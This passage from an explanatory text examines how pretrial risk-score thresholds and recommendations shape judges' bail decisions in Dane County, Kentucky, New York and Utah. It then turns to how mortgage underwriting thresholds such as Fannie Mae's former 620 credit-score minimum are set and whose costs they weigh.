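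The researchers first asked whether the violence flag should be raised at 4 points. To answer this, they had to put a number on the harm of raising the flag, which might lead to more detention and so burden the county, the defendant and the community. They set this harm at 1 unit and tried different values for the harm of a new violent offence. They also assumed a limit on how much the PSA's effect could change from one points total to the next.

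If a violent offence was between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, the safe rule was to raise the flag only at 6 points, which would remove 95% of flags. With the same data and statistical method, the safe rule was to leave the threshold at 4 if a violent offence was at least 11 times as bad.

Neither answer shows that 4 points is correct. Above a ratio of 11, the method keeps the old threshold because a mistake would be too harmful given how limited the data are. The number 11 also depends on the form of the rule and the assumptions. In another analysis, the researchers kept the threshold, looked for better points for each fact, and used a different assumption about the effects. There, the method returned to the original rule once a violent offence was counted as 5 times as bad as a flag.

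These ratios are easy to misread because a flag is much less serious than a detention. Suppose one flag in ten leads to a detention that would not otherwise have happened, and that flags do no other harm. A flag then does a tenth as much harm as a detention, so a violent offence that is 11 times as bad as a flag is only slightly worse than one detention. Most people who think a violent offence is worse than that would be in the range where the method changes nothing.

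The researchers then assigned the loss to the judge's decision to require cash bail, which is closer to what matters. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, they found no safe change to the flag, because the PSA had only small effects on the judge's decisions and on defendants' behavior.

The search for a better matrix, which used the 1,544 cases that had gone through the grid, ended in much the same way. If a violent offence was counted as no worse than a recommendation of cash bail, the safe rule was release on signature for almost everyone, though few people would accept that premise. When violent offences were given more weight, the best rule by the point estimates recommended cash bail for more people with middling scores, but this result disappeared with even a slight allowance for chance. Only three people with a new-arrest score of 3 had received a cash bail recommendation through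 the grid, and only two with a failure-to-appear score of 2, so the researchers left the matrix as it was.

That is weak support for Dane County's matrix. The grid combines scores for missed court dates and new arrests of any kind, but the study counted only new violent offences as harm. A county that uses bail mainly to get people to court would learn little from the study. The method also favours whichever rule is already in use when the evidence is uncertain. If Dane County had drawn its lines at 4 instead of 5, the method might well have kept them there. A rule that is no worse on average could still be worse for some groups, as Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

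### Kentucky adds advice to an existing score

In Dane County, judges received the scores and recommendations together, so the trial could not separate their effects. Kentucky's judges already had a score when the legislature introduced recommendations through House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011 after a decade of growth in the number of people incarcerated. The law recommended release without money bail for defendants in the low and moderate categories, who had fewer than 14 of a possible 24 points. It made no recommendation for other defendants.

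Owen would have 11 points on Kentucky's checklist if he had a steady job and had lived at the same local address for a year. He gets 7 for the pending case, 2 for the missed hearing and 2 for the past conviction. The recommendation would be release without money bail. It would stay the same if he were 22 or had missed two hearings, because the checklist did not include age or the number of missed hearings.

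About 90% of cases scored below 14, the new cutoff for recommending release without money bail. Before the law, judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that keeping that rate would have meant recommending release only for scores below 4. A pending case alone would then have disqualified a defendant from the recommendation. Choosing 14 rather than 4 was a decision about how many people should face money bail.

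A threshold of 4 would have produced the same number of lenient decisions as judges had made, but not all for the same people. Judges had granted release without money bail to about 60% of defendants with no points and 18% of those with 13. They had never applied a single cutoff to the score, partly because they heard only the category it fell into.

The legislature attached its advice to existing risk categories and did not set the 14-point cutoff. Those categories had changed on 18 March 2011, less than three months before the law took effect. Until then the high category had started at 13 points, and several answers had carried different weights. A defendant might have a pending case, a missed hearing and a past conviction for a violent felony, be on probation for that felony, and have no other risk factors. He would have scored 14 points on the old checklist, which made him high risk,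 but 12 on the new one, which made him moderate risk. The revision therefore moved him below the cutoff before any recommendation was attached to it.

### Separating the advice from the prediction

To measure the recommendation's effect, Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions by district judges between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013. The checklist stayed the same throughout. The court records contained only the categories, so she recalculated each defendant's points from the checklist answers. She left out offences for which the new law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the law could have changed which of those cases reached a judge.

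Her first method compares how decisions changed for defendants who got a recommendation and for those who did not. After June 2011, the rate of release without money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar increase in high-risk cases. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law increased lenient decisions by about half. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

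The second method compares only defendants near the line. Defendants with 13 points are almost as risky as those with 14, but after the law only those with 13 got a recommendation. They also had the milder label, "moderate", and were less likely to have a past felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap before the law from the gap after it. She then did the same at the line between low and moderate, where the label changed but the recommendation did not.

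| Gap in release without money bail | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points compared with 14 (moderate and high) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 points compared with 6 (low and moderate) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The change of 6.2 percentage points at the upper line may be slightly too large as an estimate of the recommendation's effect. Pretrial officers had to mention the risk category only after the law took effect, so some judges may have been responding to a label they had not heard before. In the second row, the earlier gap is 80% of the later one, which suggests that judges were already using the categories in about 80% of cases before the law.

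The earlier gap of 6.5 points at the upper line would then be 80% of the label's full effect plus any effect of felony convictions. The label's full effect can be at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points. The law added the missing 20%, or at most 1.6 points, and the recommendation accounts for the other 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got release without money bail, so that effect is an increase of about 30–40%. Albright's March 2024 draft gave 50% for these marginal cases, the figure McKay also reported. The lower range comes from the April 2025 version.

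The range is less certain than it looks, because it allows for what judges knew about the categories but not for sampling error. The 80% is also an estimate. If judges had used the categories in half of cases, the same arithmetic would put the lower end of the range at about zero. The data cover fewer than three months before the law, which makes the earlier gaps hard to measure.

Another of Albright's checks makes it unlikely that the effect was zero. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points, about 7% of cases. A judge could see that they were low risk without hearing the label. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, from a base of 66%.

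### Whether judges were avoiding blame

Albright explains the effect by the consequences a decision can have for the judge. In her model, a judge faces criticism for a defendant's misconduct only after a lenient decision, while a judge who sets money bail is somewhat worse off if the defendant ends up in jail. These consequences lead to a threshold in the same way as the payoffs in earlier sections, but they fall on the judge rather than the public.

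Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of being unable to pay money bail. The judge loses 1 unit if he is jailed, and 4 units if she releases him without money bail and he commits misconduct. Her expected loss is 0.5 units from setting money bail and 4 times the risk of misconduct from releasing him, so she sets money bail when the risk is above 12.5%. Then the legislature recommends release. If something goes wrong, the judge can say that she followed the recommendation, so her loss from misconduct falls to 2 units and her threshold rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk would have faced money bail before the law but is released after it, although the judge's estimate of his risk has not changed.

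If judges had learned only a defendant's category from the recommendation, it should have had no effect on those who already knew the category. That is Albright's main argument for the blame explanation, and it counts strongly against the idea that judges just learned the score. It doesn't rule out some other explanations. Judges knew that "moderate" meant riskier than "low", but not what probability it stood for. A judge who had taken it to mean a 40% risk might have concluded from the law that the real figure was lower. Judges may also have thought they ought to follow the legislature, or found it easier to agree with a recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. These last two motives would change decisions without changing anyone's prediction, but neither depends on fear of criticism. In the abstract on the working-paper page, Albright makes only the broader claim that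 recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

Albright offers some anecdotes about blame. Judges in New York City, where the law limits when they can set bail, have said in court that they released people only because they had to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. These cases make the explanation believable but don't test it, because the New York judges were talking about a binding law and the Milwaukee official was a prosecutor, not a judge.

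If recommendations shift blame, a harsh one should discourage leniency just as a lenient one encourages it, because a judge who releases someone against advice risks more blame than a judge who had no advice. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that judges used scores selectively to justify punitive conditions while facing heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. This fits the idea that judges value protection from blame. But if a judge cites a score only when it supports what she already wanted to do, the score does not change her decision, so the interviews do not show that scores made these judges harsher.

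Two other studies Albright cites suggest that Kentucky is not unusual. In one, people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended, and judges' sentences shifted with the mistakes. An arithmetic error contains no information about what a defendant deserves, so the recommendation itself must have influenced the judges. In the other, release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release people, although the risk predictions changed at the same time.

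### How long the change lasted

Albright's data end two years after the law took effect. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) covers a longer period in Kentucky, using records of more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson attributes this to judges going back to their old habits.

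Albright also found only a small increase in the number of people who left jail before trial. Some defendants who avoided money bail because of the law could probably have paid it. Kentucky's judges could also reconsider after 24 hours if a defendant had not paid, so a high first bail did not always keep someone in jail. Albright's 30–40% therefore measures the change in what judges ordered, not in how many people stayed in jail.

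Missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose. The law had changed the threshold without improving the predictions, so releasing more people was likely to cause some additional harm. Whether the law was worth it depends on how bad those harms are compared with the jailing it avoided.

Stevenson's study measures the effect of the whole reform, including the changes to arrests and the requirement that judges consider the risk categories, so it can't show how much of the decline came from judges disregarding the recommendation. Kentucky also replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013, partway through the decline.

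The blame explanation, in its simplest form, does not easily explain the fading. If following the legislature's advice protected a judge from blame in 2011, it should still have protected her in 2016. Perhaps the protection was strongest while the law was new and people were talking about it, or perhaps judges learned that voters blamed them anyway. Neither study tested these possibilities.

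## What judges do when they can override

A Kentucky judge could override the legislature's recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk", and a reader can learn little from that about why she disagreed. She may have known something about the defendant that the checklist left out, or she may have misjudged his risk. She may also have agreed about the risk but thought a missed hearing was worse than the legislature did. She disagrees with the legislature about values only in that last case, so a county deciding how much freedom to give its judges needs to know how often each of these happens.

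### One override, three explanations

Suppose a county recommends detention for anyone whose predicted risk of missing court is above 25%. A judge overrides this recommendation and releases 100 defendants whose predicted risk is 30%.

| Explanation | Her estimate of the risk | Her threshold | Number who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | 15%, correctly | 25% | 15 |
| Mistake | 15%, wrongly | 25% | 30 |
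| Different cost ratio | 30%, correctly | 40% | 30 |

In the first row, the judge has learned that these defendants missed earlier hearings because they were in hospital. In the second, she has misjudged the defendants because they were polite in court. In the third, she accepts the score but thinks detention is worse than the county does.

The record of her decisions is the same in all three cases. Outcomes help a little to distinguish them. If only 15 people miss court, she probably knew something the model didn't, but 30 missed dates would not show whether she was mistaken or just more reluctant to jail people. The county could respond to a mistake by training her or limiting her overrides. If she has a different cost ratio, better predictions won't end the disagreement, and the county has to decide whose ratio should apply.

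Harsh overrides are even harder to interpret because of the selective labels problem. If a judge jails 100 people whom the rule would release, we can't observe how many of them would have missed court.

### Finding mistakes without knowing the threshold

Researchers can sometimes detect a judge's mistake by checking whether any single threshold could explain all her decisions. Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have missed several hearings, and 45% of them miss court again. If she predicts accurately and releases only people below her threshold, her threshold must be at least 45%.

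The same judge jails 40 of every 100 defendants who have never missed a hearing. If she jails only people whose risk is above her threshold, that threshold can't be higher than the average risk of those 40. Nobody knows how many of them would have missed court, but another judge's cases set an upper limit. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a more lenient colleague releases 90 of every 100 such defendants, of whom 9 miss court. Even if all 10 people he jails would have missed court, the total is only 19 in every 100. Because cases are assigned at random, the same limit applies to the stricter judge's defendants. She releases 60, and 6 of them miss court, so at most 13 of the 40 she jails would have done so. Her threshold is therefore at most 32.5%.

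Her threshold would have to be at least 45% and at most 32.5%, which is impossible. Information missing from the records cannot explain this, because the calculation already allows for her knowing more about each defendant than they show. She is either misjudging the risks or applying different thresholds to the two kinds of defendant.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) develops a test from this kind of reasoning and applies it to individual judges in New York City. It also proves that the test needs an assumption about values. If every recorded fact about a defendant may change the judge's threshold, almost any pattern of decisions could be free of mistakes. The judge in the example might hold the strange view that jailing people who have missed hearings does more harm than jailing people who haven't, and her decisions alone cannot rule this out.

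The researcher therefore has to list the facts that may affect the threshold. Rambachan suggests following earlier research, relying on legal or social norms about which facts shouldn't matter, or trying several lists. A judge can pass the test and still be unfair. If the list includes race, a judge who predicts accurately but knowingly applies a harsher threshold to Black defendants will pass, because she is not making a prediction mistake.

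Rambachan estimated that between 2008 and 2013, at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes about defendants' risk of missing court. The true share could be higher, because a judge who predicts badly can still pass Rambachan's test if some risk threshold and some private information could have produced the same decisions. Judges who failed the test tended to treat defendants with very high and very low predicted risks as more alike than they were.

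The earlier New York study, by Kleinberg and colleagues, compared a model with the judges as a group. Rambachan argues that its conclusions about judges' mistakes require all judges to have the same preferences and equally good private information, and to apply the same threshold to every defendant. His test lets all of these vary, but he assumes that certain facts don't affect the threshold. A judge who fears violence and so jails someone likely to appear in court could still fail the test, unless it allows the threshold to depend on the facts that made her afraid.

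He then simulated replacing the judges who failed with an algorithm. When it decided only the cases of defendants at the two extremes of risk, the results were at least as good as the judges' own and up to 20% better. He measured results by combining missed court dates with detentions, and he assumed the worst about the missing outcomes. When the algorithm made all the decisions, the results could be up to 25% worse, depending on how he weighed a detention against a missed date. The case for fully replacing even these judges therefore depends partly on that weighting.

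### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

Another way to separate skill from leniency is to compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 70 of 100 defendants, but a judge releases 80. If she agrees with its ranking and is only more lenient, she will release the 80 people with the lowest risk scores, the same people the algorithm would choose if it were set to release 80. If 16 of her 80 commit misconduct but only 14 of the algorithm's 80 would have done so, her leniency cannot explain the difference.

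Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made this comparison in a large mid-Atlantic city that had adopted a pretrial risk tool earlier than most places. They counted both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct. Some people whom the algorithm would have released had gone to jail, so the researchers had to estimate whether those people would have committed misconduct if released. Among all defendants below a given score, they measured how misconduct rates changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extended that trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone in the group.

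On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so they must have been using something it lacked.

The better judges overrode about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so they were not simply more lenient or stricter. They were also similar in age, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors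 that do predict it. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required addiction treatment or mental health counselling.

One of the researchers' checks gives especially clear evidence of mistakes by judges. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. Such a case gives judges almost no information about the next defendant. It also should not change a settled view of how bad different errors are, though the judges may have been afraid of blame.

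The researchers also asked the judges what they considered when setting money bail. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts might be able to teach the better judges' habits. That is plausible, but the sample had only 62 judges. The top 10% were therefore about six people, so the findings about what made them better are only suggestive.

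Holding the release rate fixed removes disagreements about how many people to release, but not about which people deserve leniency. Suppose a judge will release one of two defendants, whose risks are 20% and 30%. She releases the riskier one because he cares for two children. She predicted both risks correctly, but her choice scores worse than the algorithm's in the comparison.

Angelova and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to the law. In the city they studied, judges may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases a defendant for the sake of his children is pursuing an aim the law excludes. The results were also similar when the researchers changed the definition of misconduct, weighted kinds of misconduct by their social cost, or looked separately at groups defined by age, race, education and charge. Those checks make it less likely that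 other aims explain the whole gap. But the researchers measured judges' performance against the law's aim, so someone who thinks bail judges should consider a defendant's children may not agree that the judges they faulted did worse.

### Overrides that reflect other aims

In sentencing, a judge may openly consider aims other than preventing crime. In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The score treats youth as a sign of high risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that judges often departed from its recommendations in favour of young offenders.

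Youth can raise someone's risk and also be a reason for leniency. Suppose two men commit the same burglary. One is 19 and has a 40% risk of reoffending, while the other is 45 and has a 25% risk. A judge might think that the younger man is less to blame, or that prison would do more damage to the rest of his life. If her threshold for prison is 50% for him and 20% for the older man, she will imprison only the older man, even though his risk is lower, and a more accurate score would not change her mind.

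The judges knew each offender's age, and youth is a familiar reason for leniency in sentencing, so a difference in values seems a more likely explanation than the judges underestimating how often young people reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that judges also departed from the advice in favour of people who were married or employed. Departures from the advice led to longer sentences for Black defendants, which the review suggests may reflect bias.

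Letting judges override can therefore lead to both leniency and discrimination. If a state wants leniency for young offenders, it could write a higher threshold for them into the recommendation. Judges would then have less need to override, and young offenders would depend less on which judge they got. The state would also have to defend the age rule in public.

In an earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation of release without money bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The legislature's recommendation was the same for both groups, so the gap came from the judges' decisions.

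This may have happened because judges applied a lower threshold to Black defendants, overestimated their risk, or responded to facts missing from the data. More accurate information might reduce the gap if judges overestimated the risk, but probably not if they applied a lower threshold.

### The Dane County and Utah trials

A randomised trial can show whether giving judges a recommendation improves their decisions, even if it can't explain each override. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) compared the Dane County judge's errors with and without the PSA, using interim data on the trial's 1,891 cases. They counted cash bail as a false positive if the defendant would not have been arrested again after release on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a false negative if the defendant was arrested again.

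False positives are hard to count because nobody knows which people facing cash bail would have caused no harm without it. The researchers used the random assignment to deal with this. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, including the same unknown number who would be harmless if released. If the judge releases 500 harmless people without the PSA and 510 with it, she has imposed ten fewer needless cash bails with the PSA, whatever the unknown number is.

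Showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change either kind of error or their total. The judge agreed with its recommendation in nearly 70% of cases without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. Much of the agreement in such a trial is therefore not evidence that the judge is following advice. The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the PSA would help. The best rule they found, showing it only when a defendant had a violence flag and fairly high scores, would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

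When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher. If the judge had always followed the PSA, more harmless people would have received cash bail. The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release, and its choices were also harsher than the judge's.

Whether the judge did better overall than the PSA alone depends on how bad a false positive (a needless cash bail) is relative to a false negative (a new crime). The data clearly favoured the judge if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio, the result was unclear, and no ratio between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the PSA. Someone who thinks a new crime is worse than a needless cash bail has a ratio below 1, so they cannot conclude from the trial whether the judge or the PSA made better decisions.

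These results also depend on the cutoff for cash bail in the county's matrix. If the cutoff had been 6 instead of 5, the same scores would have led to more lenient recommendations. The trial therefore tested the county's decision rule as well as the PSA's predictions. It also involved only one judge.

In four Utah counties, judges were much harsher than the advice. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests from a trial with the same basic design. The judges made their first bail decisions from paper files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, the police officer's account of the arrest and any criminal records they looked up. For one group of defendants, they also saw the PSA. The table shows each combination as a share of all cases in the group.

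| Recommendation and decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

When the PSA recommended release, judges set cash bail in about 80% of cases if they could not see the recommendation and about 72% if they could. Across all cases, judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA and 23.6% when they did. Each group had about 5,000 cases, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The PSA seems to have made these judges somewhat more lenient, though they still overrode most recommendations to release.

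Raw rearrest rates cannot show whether the judges were right to be harsh. In the group without the PSA, 9.8% of defendants whom both the judge and the PSA would release were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those for whom the PSA recommended release but the judge set cash bail. The judges may have spotted riskier people, but cash bail may itself have changed the outcome, by keeping some people in jail for a while or causing others to lose their jobs.

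Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite an earlier review of 22 studies that found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They also found little sign that judges rely too heavily on scores. In Virginia, the effect of the recommendations weakened over time.

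The effects on some defendants can be larger than these averages. Kentucky's recommendation, for instance, had a substantial effect on defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The PSA also seems to have affected decisions more in Utah than in Dane County, perhaps because Utah's judges had less information and their decisions without the PSA differed more from its advice. The trials don't show which of these differences mattered.

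### Scores that compare the possible actions

Because a risk score covers only what happens after release, it can't show how much cash bail would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of a new arrest if released. Cash bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 30%. If a new arrest counts as 1 unit of harm and cash bail as 0.1, the expected harm is:

| | Release | Cash bail |
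|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Second defendant | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 |

The court should set cash bail for the first defendant and release the second. No risk score threshold would produce both decisions, because the defendants have the same score.

Imai and colleagues propose triage scores to deal with this problem. A triage score describes what a defendant would do under each action the court might take. With two actions, there are four types of defendant:

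- A safe defendant would not be arrested again under either action.
- A preventable case would be arrested again only if released.
- A backlash case would be arrested again only if the court set cash bail.
- A hopeless case would be arrested again either way.

A risk score groups preventable cases with hopeless ones because both kinds of defendant would be arrested if released without cash bail, but cash bail would prevent an arrest only in the preventable cases. The score also groups safe defendants with backlash cases, in which cash bail would cause an arrest.

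Nobody can observe what the same person would do under both actions, so no data can show exactly how many defendants belong to each type. Imai and colleagues avoid needing these numbers by calculating the losses for each action separately and adding them up. They then need only the risk of arrest after release and the risk after cash bail, which they estimate by comparing similar defendants whom judges treated differently. This works only if the researchers account for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. They had the files the judges used, including the police officers' written accounts, which makes this assumption more believable than in most bail studies.

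The method can also include regret, an extra cost when a different action would have turned out well. Suppose the court gives no weight to arrests after cash bail, an arrest after release costs 1 unit, and cash bail costs 0.1. The court should then set cash bail when the risk of arrest after release is above 10%. If needless cash bail adds 0.5 units of regret, cash bail at a risk of r costs 0.1 + 0.5 × (1 − r), and the threshold rises to 40%. This change reflects the court's much stronger objection to imposing cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested if released, rather than a change in its prediction.

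Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah also depends on how bad cash bail is compared with an arrest. Judges who saw the PSA set cash bail in about 53 fewer cases per 1,000. Suppose this led to five more arrests per 1,000 cases. If a county thinks cash bail is a tenth as bad as an arrest, 53 fewer cases of cash bail are equivalent to avoiding 5.3 arrests, which outweighs the five added, so the county would want judges to see the PSA. If it thinks cash bail is only a twentieth as bad, the benefit falls to 2.65 arrests, and it would prefer that judges not see the PSA.

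Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of penalties, using missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests as outcomes. Judges did better with the PSA under some combinations and better without it under others, and the rest were inconclusive. A higher penalty for imposing cash bail generally favoured the PSA, as did giving a little weight to regret about needless cash bail. Increasing that weight further had less additional effect, because in their calculations it also raised the penalty for releasing someone whose arrest cash bail would have prevented.

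Nobody has yet built a triage score for judges to use in bail decisions. The researchers describe the framework and use it to evaluate past decisions. A working version would need good estimates of how each defendant would respond to each action, which is harder than predicting what happens after release. A county would also have to state more of its values, including how much worse it considers needless cash bail than cash bail that prevents an arrest.

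### Whether seeing a score changes the weight of risk

A judge who sees a number for risk, but none for the harm of jail, might start to care more about risk. Her threshold would then change without anyone having argued for a new one. People usually assume that a score changes only a judge's estimate of the risk.

Experiments on prediction can't show how much risk people would accept when deciding whom to release, because they ask only how likely an outcome is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in one such study, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), advice made people's predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's.

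In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make decisions about either pretrial release or government home-improvement loans, and showed some of them a risk score. They examined how people's decisions depended on the risk they perceived. This let them distinguish a change in someone's estimate of risk from a change in how that person acted on it.

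Scores changed how people acted on risk in both settings. In the bail task, people who saw a score became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious at a given level of risk, which reduced the amount of aid by 8.3%. Better predictions can therefore come with an unintended change in the decision rule. For loans, the effect is similar to a government giving more weight to defaults than it had before.

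These were members of the public making decisions with no real consequences. Judges deal with risk every day and may already have firm thresholds. Utah's judges became more lenient when they saw the PSA, but they also received a recommendation, which was usually to release the defendant. The trial can't show whether the scores alone would have made them more cautious.

Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), model a decision-maker who has a reason to avoid going against advice. Suppose a judge thinks that releasing someone who then misses court is four times as bad as jailing someone who would have appeared, so she detains defendants whose risk of missing court is above 20%. The tool gives a defendant a risk of 22% and recommends detention. The judge learns that he missed an earlier hearing because he was in hospital,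 and correctly lowers her estimate to 15%. Without the recommendation, she would release him. But if he misses court after she has overridden the tool, she expects to feel or be treated as though the mistake were twice as bad. Her threshold therefore falls to 1 / (1 + 8), or about 11%, and she jails him.

In this example, the judge has useful information and still makes the wrong decision by her own original standard. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore consider tools that sometimes withhold their recommendation. A county might show a recommendation only when the score is far from the threshold, and let the judge decide closer cases without one. This could keep the benefit of what good judges know, but in the mid-Atlantic city most judges' overrides did harm. To tell whether withholding advice would help, the county would need to know how well its own judges decide close cases.

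## Loan thresholds, and who the law treats as the decision-maker

In bail cases, the county that writes a recommendation and the judge who receives it both answer to the public. A loan application may pass through several private companies, each with its own costs, and the applicant usually deals with only one of them.

### From the credit bureau to the buyer of the loan

Nadia, an invented applicant, wants a mortgage. The lender gets her credit score from a credit bureau, a company that records how people have repaid their debts. The best-known score in the US is FICO, which runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers meaning lower risk. The lender then enters her income, debts and savings into underwriting software. Many lenders use Desktop Underwriter, which belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Freddie Mac, the other large government-sponsored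 buyer, has its own system.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) describes how these systems reduce their assessments to categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The lender checks Nadia's documents and decides whether to lend. If it does, it will probably sell the loan.

| | What it contributes | Threshold it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | A score | Usually none |
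| Underwriting software | A risk assessment and a recommendation | Applies the buyer's threshold |
| Lender | The final decision | May be stricter than the buyer, or keep loans the buyer refuses |
| Buyer | Money for the loan | The minimum standard for loans it will buy |

The lender makes the final decision, but the buyer's threshold may matter more. Suppose the lender would gain $10,000 by keeping Nadia's loan if she repaid and lose $90,000 if she defaulted. It would break even at a 10% risk of default. If it instead sells the loan for a $4,000 profit, the buyer bears the loss from a default, so the lender makes the same $4,000 whether her risk is 2% or 20%. The lender therefore has little reason to apply any threshold except the buyer's.

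The lender still keeps some of the risk, because it can be liable for selling a loan that breaks Fannie Mae's rules even if the software recommended approval. This gives it good reason to check Nadia's payslips, but not to worry about a risky loan that follows the rules. "Ineligible" means only that the buyer won't take the loan on its usual terms. The lender can make the loan anyway if it is willing to keep it, perhaps at a higher interest rate or with a larger down payment.

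Following the recommendation can also protect the lender. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) offers lenders relief when a borrower turns out to have undisclosed debts. The relief covers only non-mortgage debts, and only when the software has recommended approval and issued a message granting the relief. As with Kentucky's judges, the recommendation can change the consequences of a mistake for the person who follows it, as well as what that person believes about the risk.

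### What replaced the 620 minimum

Until November 2025, a borrower applying alone through Desktop Underwriter generally needed a credit score of at least 620. For people applying together, the software took each person's middle score from the credit bureaus and required an average of at least 620.

Fannie Mae announced in its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) that it would remove both minimums for loan files created on or after 16 November 2025. It replaced them with a "minimum credit risk standard" that uses the software's assessment of the borrower's credit. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

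Fannie Mae moved the threshold from the credit score to its software's estimate of default risk. Suppose one applicant has a score of 610 but a long record of paying small debts on time, and the software puts her risk of default at 3%. Another has a score of 640 but has recently borrowed heavily, and his risk is 6%. The old minimum score excluded the first applicant and allowed the second to continue, but a 5% limit on estimated risk would do the reverse.

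Fannie Mae set both the old rule and the new one. The main difference for applicants is that they could see the old threshold. Someone with a score of 612 knew she was eight points short and could try to pay off a credit card before applying. The release notes refer to a published list of the factors in the new assessment but give no number for the minimum standard, so applicants can't tell how much risk is too much.

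The practical effect may be small. Bill Pulte, the federal housing director, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting" (Mortgage Professional America, *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*). Lenders must still request scores for all borrowers (National Mortgage News, *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*). A lender can also keep the old cutoff of 620 as its own minimum, and it would then reject a borrower with a score of 610 even if Fannie Mae would buy the loan.

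### A profitable loan can still be a bad loan

A lender's profit threshold leaves out the borrower's gains and losses. On a small, high-interest loan, for example, the lender might gain £150 if the borrower repays and lose £200 if he defaults. For the borrower, a repaid loan might be worth £100 after interest, because it lets him fix the car he drives to work. A default might cost him £400 in fees, debt collection and worse credit.

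| Whose gains and losses count | Highest acceptable risk of default |
|---|---|
| The lender's | 43% |
| The borrower's | 20% |
| Both, equally | 29% |

At a risk of 35%, on average the lender makes £27.50 and the borrower loses £75. A lender that wants profit will approve him, and he may well accept, since he probably doesn't know his risk and needs the car now. Neighbours, relatives and taxpayers may bear further costs that neither the lender nor the borrower considers.

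If the loan saved the borrower's job, his own threshold could instead be higher than the lender's. So to judge whether a lender is too strict or too lenient, we need to know both its approval rate and what happens to borrowers after they get the money.
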